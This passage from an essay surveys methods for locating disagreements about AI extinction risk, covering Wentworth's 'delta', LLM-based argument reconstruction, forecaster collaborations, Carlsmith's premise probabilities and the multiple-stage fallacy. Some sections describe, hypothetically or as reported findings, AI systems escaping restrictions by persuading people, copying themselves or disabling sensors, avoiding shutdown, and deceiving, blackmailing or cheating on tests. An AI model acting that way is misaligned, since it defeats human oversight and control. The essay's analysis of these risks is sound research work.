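Reconstruction deals with one argument at a time, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares two people's whole background models by looking for one belief that, if changed, would turn the first model into the second. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, imagines two computer programs that could give very different results even though they differ only in one setting, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. He calls a difference like this a delta. Unlike a crux, which bears on a particular conclusion, a delta accounts for most of what two people disagree about.

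Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that AIs and people will form much the same concepts, so a strong AI could represent most human ideas accurately. Wentworth accepts the hypothesis, but assumed it was false to see what else would change.

Suppose an AI thinks in concepts that no human idea translates into. Its developers couldn't give it human values, because it would have no way to represent them. They couldn't rely on it to follow instructions, because it wouldn't understand what people meant. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would be using its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fit that concept and used fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only loose correlations with anything they recognized. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom is entirely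 reasonable in that world. If the hypothesis is true and an AI's concepts do translate into ours, all of these ways to align it might work.

Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at roughly 10–20%. Combined with the 99%, that implies about a 10–20% chance of doom, without counting anything that might go wrong if AIs do share our concepts.

In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky accepted only part of the diagnosis. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had recognizable thoughts about electrons. He expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He thought human values depend heavily on such concepts, as does corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He also doubted that current machine learning could reliably point an AI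 at any goal its builders chose, even if the AI could represent that goal, and he guessed that this accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth answered that he shared this doubt and that his hopes rested mostly on other methods.

The attempt to trace the disagreement to one belief didn't quite succeed, but it led to the narrower question of whether an AI would share the particular concepts that alignment needs. Another commenter argued that an AI good at predicting people would need some concept of human values, because values affect what people do. The AI wouldn't necessarily adopt those values, but researchers might be able to find the concept inside it and use it.

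This method can't reveal an assumption that both people share. Wentworth's story of doom starts with people building superhuman agents that pursue goals, a step he treats as obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, would object to that step before the question of concepts came up. To find the assumptions that two worried people share, it helps to compare them with someone who isn't worried.

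### What a model has to contain

Formal models have hidden assumptions too, because anyone who builds one has to leave out most of the world. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model must include to help evaluate an argument for extinction risk from AI. In their example, Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be wrong about many other things and still be useful for testing Bob's objection, as long as the Moon moves in it.

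Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would cause human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This version is weak because it applies only to unlimited optimization, which may be impossible in practice. They take no position on whether it is true. They break down one representative argument for it and derive a requirement from each step.

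| Step in the argument | What a model must therefore include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | Ideas such as "human" and "harm" are not basic building blocks | A game in which the only moves are "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference center whose parts are inert |
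| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | At least one realistic way around them | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a power-seeking robot that is useful for answering hard questions. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a human to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer over WiFi, erase the chalk, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the circle. It might also discover a trick its owners never imagined. Using a model that allows none of these possibilities means assuming from the start that restrictions work.

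Any theoretical model must also be one that its makers at least tried to make reasonably accurate, and an outstanding team of experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker are simple enough to meet this last requirement. The real world is too complex to meet it, though it meets all the others.

Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so a model that met all of them might be too complicated to solve. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if there is one, might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

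They offer this as a possibility and haven't proved that every adequate model would be too hard to solve. They also think researchers might split the problem into parts that simpler models can handle. If they are right about the difficulty, both sides have reason to be less confident.

### What the disputes turn on

Wentworth compared himself with one other person. A patient person could reconstruct a few dozen arguments by hand, but Koçak and colleagues used language models to reconstruct nearly two thousand. Their study, released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman, who has a technical background, interviews scientists, technology executives and others, typically for two or three hours.

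Language models first summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them from each summary, marked each premise as explicit or implicit, and sorted it into one of five types. For each task, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

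This produced 1,943 conclusions, most supported by a single argument with about five premises. For 76% of the conclusions, at least one premise was implicit. Guests usually stated their facts and predictions but often left out value judgments and definitions, perhaps because these seemed too obvious to mention.

Koçak and colleagues found no significant difference between optimists and pessimists in how much they left unsaid, after accounting for the topic and the kind of speaker. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average, 5.85 against 5.47 for optimistic ones. These figures count premises without weighing their importance, so they can't show which side's unstated premises are more doubtful. But they don't support the idea that mainly one side relies on hidden assumptions.

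To find out what the disputes are about, Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs as conclusions that one person could not hold together. The researchers then used the models to find the premises that clashed and to identify the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

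| Type of premise | Example | Left implicit, all topics | Share of premises, existential-risk disputes | Share of root disagreements, existential-risk disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AIs can stop rogue ones | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
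| Evaluative | Extinction would be terrible | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is not science | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about 39% of the premises in these disputes but about 66% of the root disagreements. Speakers cited many facts but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed more about how AI will develop and what it will cause. The same conclusions appear in many pairs, so Koçak and colleagues checked whether a few of them accounted for the result. The extra share of causal disagreements was 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 16.9.

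The root disagreements are different in other debates about AI. In disputes over jobs, nearly half were about forecasts. In disputes over AI and human relationships, about 30% were about values. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who runs an AI companion company, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he valued real human contact more. The models can evidently detect a conflict over values when it is prominent, so it is more credible that they found relatively few in the debate over extinction.

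LeCun and Yampolskiy are one of the pairs. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can good AIs prevent rogue ones from doing irreversible damage?
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about risks that allow no second chance?

The other four questions, including whether AI safety is more like perfecting a turbojet or building a perpetual motion machine, depend on the one about gradual improvement. The question about countermeasures also came up in reconstructing LeCun's argument. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, so they would not resolve their disagreement by debating how bad it would be.

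The models classified the dispute over countermeasures as factual, which is doubtful. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether the historical pattern will hold for AI. LeCun can also accept that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, since that is true by definition. He denies that AI's failures will be that bad, which is a forecast. Reclassifying this dispute would slightly strengthen the overall pattern, but the difficulty of classifying it shows that the boundaries between the types are blurry.

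Some disputes don't fit any of the five types. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI might escape human control. They disagree partly about what kind of argument should count as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what is a good reason to believe something. The finding that values play a small part therefore doesn't mean that more data would settle the other disputes. That finding also comes from the guests of a single podcast, whose discussions tend to be scientific and technical. Activists or members of parliament might argue more about values.

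### Can language models recover what a speaker left unsaid?

The 76% figure depends on the models' ability to identify unstated premises. They start from the assumption that the speaker meant to give a coherent argument, then infer what else would have to be true for it to work. A person would reconstruct the argument the same way, and the models can go wrong in the same ways a person can.

The models sensibly added to Andreessen's argument the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, which he needs to demand extraordinary proof. But they also added the premise that arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation, which is almost exactly his conclusion. Govier warned about this kind of filler. If it is common, some of the implicit premises behind the 76% figure would add nothing new.

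The models can also miss an important premise. They listed 15 premises for LeCun's conclusion and marked all of them as explicit. They left out his assumption that early failures will be survivable, and found it only when they compared him with Yampolskiy, who rejects it. Mill wanted students to hear objections from people who believe them, and this case suggests that language models also need an opposing argument to find premises like this one.

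Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the work on 30 of the summaries. The students first extracted the arguments themselves, then judged those the models had extracted. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After improvements, in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This strong result mainly shows that the extracted arguments matched the summaries, which language models had written. The students didn't compare the arguments with the original interviews, and by the June check they had already reviewed the same 30 summaries once.

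The models also disagreed fairly often about which premises were in dispute. In the debate over existential risk, the two models that worked independently both found the conflict about 74% of the time, but they traced it to exactly the same premises only about 60% of the time. The broad pattern across thousands of pairs is therefore more reliable than the result for any one pair.

Nobody asked the speakers whether they accepted the premises the models supplied. A model may correctly identify what an argument needs even though the speaker never thought of it or would have defended the conclusion some other way. Even Wentworth, who knew Yudkowsky's work well, got only a partial endorsement from him. A useful test would be to delete premises that speakers stated and see whether the models restore them. Until someone runs tests like this, it's safest to treat a recovered premise as something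 to check with the speaker.

### Does finding the disagreement reduce it?

People might disagree because many have never heard the other side's premises, in which case stating those premises should help. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to explain how Yampolskiy could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero. Field emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field had also joined.

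Respondents rated nine statements, which Field based on common objections in interviews with AI researchers. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The groupings are loose, because Field linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest. The two groups also had some common ground, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

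Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The study's abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the vocabulary were more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

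Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The survey can't establish that, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak (0.23), and safety researchers, who are both well informed and worried, account for some of it.

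Field also tested whether reading an argument changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes also does little to make up for unfamiliarity.

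The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a much more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarizes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics included nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

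At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's full report, that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

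Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this result well, because the skeptics had spent weeks studying the arguments, and both groups could summarize each other's views well. But the skeptics may have missed something significant. A commenter on the summary pointed out that the concerned group's own statement of its position began by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics' version left this out. The point matters because it changes whether extinction or survival depends on a long chain of premises, and therefore which outcome's probability would be estimated by multiplying theirs.

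The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which here meant events observable by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the two forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

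An event can change one person's estimate substantially without bringing it much closer to someone else's. In one of the report's illustrations, a skeptic starts at 1% and would rise to about 3.4% if a certain event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Either change is large relative to 1%, but small compared with the gap between the skeptic and someone at 25%. Participants even found questions whose answers would be expected to move the two groups' estimates further apart. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while skeptics wanted to see whether AI would produce lethal technologies or actually seek power.

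The discussion showed that the two groups agreed more than their headline numbers suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and concerned participants gave 40%. They disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

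The remaining disagreement was partly about broader assumptions. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that this willingness comes from their position and not from a general preference, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs a theory to explain why history is a poor guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether people who trust such arguments also trust them on other subjects, and whether they make more accurate forecasts.

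The Forecasting Research Institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so it isn't surprising that few changed their minds. Adversarial collaborations on other scientific questions rarely convert people to the other side's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% of the responses described a change of belief, 24% described none, and the other 41% said it was complicated, often because both sides had refined their theories. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about the year 2100.

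The participants' answers suggest that a change of mind among their peers might also move them. For each group, this would be one of the most informative events. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they can't rule out that people want to agree with their friends and colleagues.

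## Does listing the premises distort the probability?

The concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that survival depends on many things going right. Many skeptics think that extinction depends on many things happening. It matters which outcome is treated this way, because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

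The multiplication rule is correct, but adding a step can never raise the product and usually lowers it. Someone who lists six conditions for catastrophe may therefore reach a very different answer from someone who lists six conditions for survival, even if both multiply correctly.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the rule to an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070.

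| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
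| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also invited readers to substitute their own probabilities for his. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, for example, would get about 8% if they left the other probabilities unchanged.

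Even in 2021, he had little confidence in the 5%. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Critics can also dispute a premise without disputing the multiplication, as Thorstad does with instrumental convergence.

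### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting almost any event into stages can make it look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* takes its main example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

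Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but he objects to Silver's estimates for the later stages. If Trump won the early contests, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so Silver should have put his chances in the later ones well above 50%.

Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened rarely change their beliefs as much as they would if they had watched them happen. Yudkowsky describes two other errors. People forget there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so the final probability shrinks with every stage they add. He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the second error. To match the markets, someone would have had to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention,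 which would have sounded rash.

One embarrassing forecast isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He added that businesses often multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

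Businesses can check those rates against past customers, but forecasters have no past superintelligences to check their estimates against. Kaufman also concedes that it's really hard to imagine having seen all the earlier steps happen, and says this is a reason to take predictions made this way less seriously.

### Can the same case be a list of ways to fail?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, suspected in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the 5% reflected the format of the argument more than the evidence. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will choose probabilities near 50%, so an argument with n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

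Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the format alone determined the answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher probability. But Carlsmith deliberately kept his versions consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

Soares estimated the three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six premises gave 69%. The difference between the two formats was eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. The format would have made a larger difference for someone more inclined to give middling probabilities, but most of this disagreement seems to be about AI rather than the number of premises.

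Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that any one item on that list would be enough, so middling probabilities push the chance of survival up. He wanted a list of things that must all go right, and gave an example with three: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. His probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he offered only as an illustration, give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving.

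Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also denied that every argument can be split into steps equally well in either direction. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, three unlikely things must happen for the prediction to come true.

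*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly criticizes Carlsmith for asking how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how likely they are to reach a state where one is extremely improbable. The world may still be in danger even if it reaches 2070 without a catastrophe.

Soares (2022) later made a fuller case, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, that disaster could happen in many ways. He argues that humanity survives only if the world is in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe, researchers solve the technical problem in time, and the organization that first builds the AI handles it well. Each of these conditions has its own list of requirements. "Disjunctive" means that any one of many failures would be enough for ruin. Soares considers ruin more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

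Soares anticipates the charge that he has committed the same fallacy in reverse. He says the requirements are correlated, because a society competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. However many requirements he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This correction is fair, but it makes his conclusion depend heavily on one broad judgment, which he supports largely with the poor response to COVID-19. A commenter noticed that his list also omits a premise his conclusion needs, that a rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity.

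Listing routes to disaster can also inflate a probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns. Ten unrelated routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is under 10%. Few people can reliably tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk when neither event has ever happened.

### A 2.6% chance of catastrophe

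In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote a critical review of the book, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes and answers that review at length. The blogger lists five things that might prevent catastrophe and estimates each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

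| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training, in which people reward good behavior, is enough to make them safe | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut dangerous AI down | 40% |
| A hostile superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 2.6%. The blogger also points out that even a reader who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of failing should put the total at only 59%, and one who gives each an 80% chance should put it at about a third. This is a good argument against being nearly certain of doom while admitting real doubt about every step. The blogger still finds a 2.6% risk appalling and thinks the world should be doing far more about it.

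Harms accuses the blogger of all three errors Yudkowsky describes, and also objects to counting the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. The book's title is about what happens if somebody does, so the chance that nobody will isn't evidence against it. Harms is right about this, but removing that row raises the total only to 2.9%.

The blogger's appeal to an "outside view" of each step, a judgment that sets aside the details of the case, is a bigger problem. Harms imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on for a century. A 99% chance sounds reasonable for any one year, but multiplied over 100 years it implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Here dividing the century into years makes survival look unlikely, and a skeptic would rightly ask where the 99% came from.

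Harms also names disasters that the list leaves out. People might use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a risk the blogger counts separately and puts at about 8%. A single rogue AI might do irreparable damage even if most others are aligned, or people might gradually lose control to machines that outcompete them.

The blogger had already answered the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy by pointing out that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it entails. But writing "given that" before a figure doesn't guarantee that the figure accounts for the earlier failures. If both ordinary training and the best alternatives have failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, or companies are more careless. Carelessness would also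 make them slower to act on a near miss. Raising the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that people don't shut the AI down from 40% to 70%, increases the total from 2.6% to 9%. These new numbers are no better supported than the old ones, but they show how much the total depends on two guesses about an unfamiliar world. Harms, who dislikes such figures, gives reasons to think 2.6% is too low but doesn't establish a higher one.

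### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, because disaster has to pass through holes in all four. If each has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

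The arithmetic works the same way as the blogger's, and a fifth survival story would lower the chance of doom. The format pushes estimates toward doom because readers' doubts about specific stories fall on stories of survival. Someone who finds every specific story about the future improbable, and gives each of these four a 10% chance, ends up with the 66% chance of doom. If the same person gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a 10% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million. Cappelen and colleagues chose their format partly to move the burden of proof to optimists, who then have to explain how humanity survives instead of criticizing a story about its destruction.

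Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that this method overestimates the danger if it overlooks a way to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AIs where aligned ones restrain the others. The traditional method, which starts from premises that lead to catastrophe, underestimates the danger if it overlooks a route to disaster. Dung suggests using both methods to approach the answer from above and below. That would work well if the individual probabilities were right, but if the stages are badly estimated, even a complete list can produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

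Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to skip it, such as illness or a better party. The friend might stay home for some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison is too favorable to their list, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no comparable experience with AI that could destroy humanity.

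The probability assigned to a listed stage can also depend on unstated premises. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc examines the reasons that Cappelen and colleagues give for doubting that powerful AI would have safe goals. One is that its goals will conflict with people's. Svarc replies that nation-states have conflicting goals too, and this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Another reason is instrumental convergence. Svarc notes that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The argument would count heavily against safety only if, for a wide range of goals, an AI does best by seeking power even if that means destroying humanity. Svarc finds no defense of that claim in Cappelen and colleagues' paper.

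In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that states keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which might not work between humanity and something vastly more powerful. They also say they were trying only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. That is reasonable, but a reader who multiplies four numbers together needs to know by how much, and that depends on the unstated premises Svarc identified. Svarc likes the four-part framework and observes that anyone could negate each survival story to produce a matching list of "doom stories".

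### When stages share a cause

Disaster is more likely if the layers of protection tend to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each survival story faces its own challenge, but those challenges may share a cause. For instance, a government too disorganized to ban dangerous research may also be bad at making companies monitor their systems. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes simple "linear" models of risk and argues that, for someone with no reason to favor any outcome, the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it might first seem.

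An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that catastrophe requires five stages, each with an 80% chance overall. If the stages are treated as independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But the 80% could be an average over two equally likely worlds: one where alignment is very hard and institutions are weak, so each stage has a 98% chance, and a safer one where each has a 62% chance. If the stages are independent within each world, the chance of all five is about 90% in the dangerous world and 9% in the safer one, so the overall chance is about 50%.

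The gap arises because each completed stage is evidence that we are in the dangerous world.

| Stage | Chance that we are in the dangerous world, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 61% | 84% |
| 3 | 71% | 88% |
| 4 | 80% | 91% |
| 5 | 86% | 93% |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 50%. Using 80% for all five stages repeats Silver's mistake and gives 33%. The same correction helps the optimist when survival requires all five stages to go right, because it raises humanity's chance of survival from 33% to 50%.

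Dependence can also make a chain *less* likely. An AI that caused a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the chance of losing control completely. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible, and notes that high-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Soares expects people to waste any such warning, because COVID-19 did trillions of dollars of damage and, in his view, the world still didn't get serious about dangerous research on viruses. Anyone who estimates the probability of the stage after the trillion-dollar disaster has to assume something about how people would respond to it, even if they don't say so.

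### What a list of premises is good for

Listing premises is more useful for locating a disagreement than for producing a trustworthy total probability. Carlsmith and Soares both put numbers on the same three premises. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for whether people will be able to build the relevant AI, 2.7 times for whether safe versions will be much harder to build, and nearly five times for whether unsafe versions would go on to disempower humanity. They should therefore spend most of any discussion on the last premise. They would gain little by debating whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since Carlsmith already gives that premise 95%, and raising it to 100% would hardly change his total.

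Before estimating the probability of a stage, it helps to describe in a few sentences a world in which the earlier stages have happened. For the blogger's fourth safeguard, this means picturing companies that have tried their best alignment methods and still made a dangerous AI, then asking what those companies and their governments would do after a near miss.

It also helps to divide the problem in more than one way, for example by listing the requirements for catastrophe and then, separately, those for survival. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but often they won't. A reader who found both Carlsmith's original figures and Soares's illustrative ones sensible would believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of catastrophe, but other kinds are unlikely to account for most of the missing 72.5%. This reader has probably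 accepted too many middling probabilities, or treated some things as necessary that aren't.

Guessing the total probability directly is another useful comparison, though it isn't automatically more reliable. As Carlsmith observes, a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another is better, and an argument with very few premises may just leave necessary steps unstated. If the estimates still disagree after revision, it makes sense to report all of them and say which premise accounts for most of the difference.

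## Does the case for catastrophe assume an AI with one goal?

In January 2026, a public dispute began over whether the case for catastrophe assumes an AI with one goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that the usual pessimistic argument "masks many hidden assumptions". He said one of the most important is that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Pessimists replied that they had never assumed this. Until both sides agree that the argument contains this premise, nobody can sensibly assign it a probability.

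Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he takes the danger seriously. He thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only a year or two away, and compared it to a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world. He wrote that this country would have a fairly good shot at taking over if it chose to. He disagrees with the pessimists about whether it would choose to.

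Amodei rejects two confident answers. The first is that an AI will only do what its makers train it to do, so it can no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner can. He points out that models have already deceived people, blackmailed fictional employees and cheated on tests. The second is that training will inevitably make a powerful AI seek power. This view applies instrumental convergence to training. An AI that practices a huge variety of tasks is supposed to pick up the habit of seeking power, either as an urge or as a conclusion it reaches afresh on each task. Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a tidy story about training turns out to be wrong.

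### A character instead of a goal

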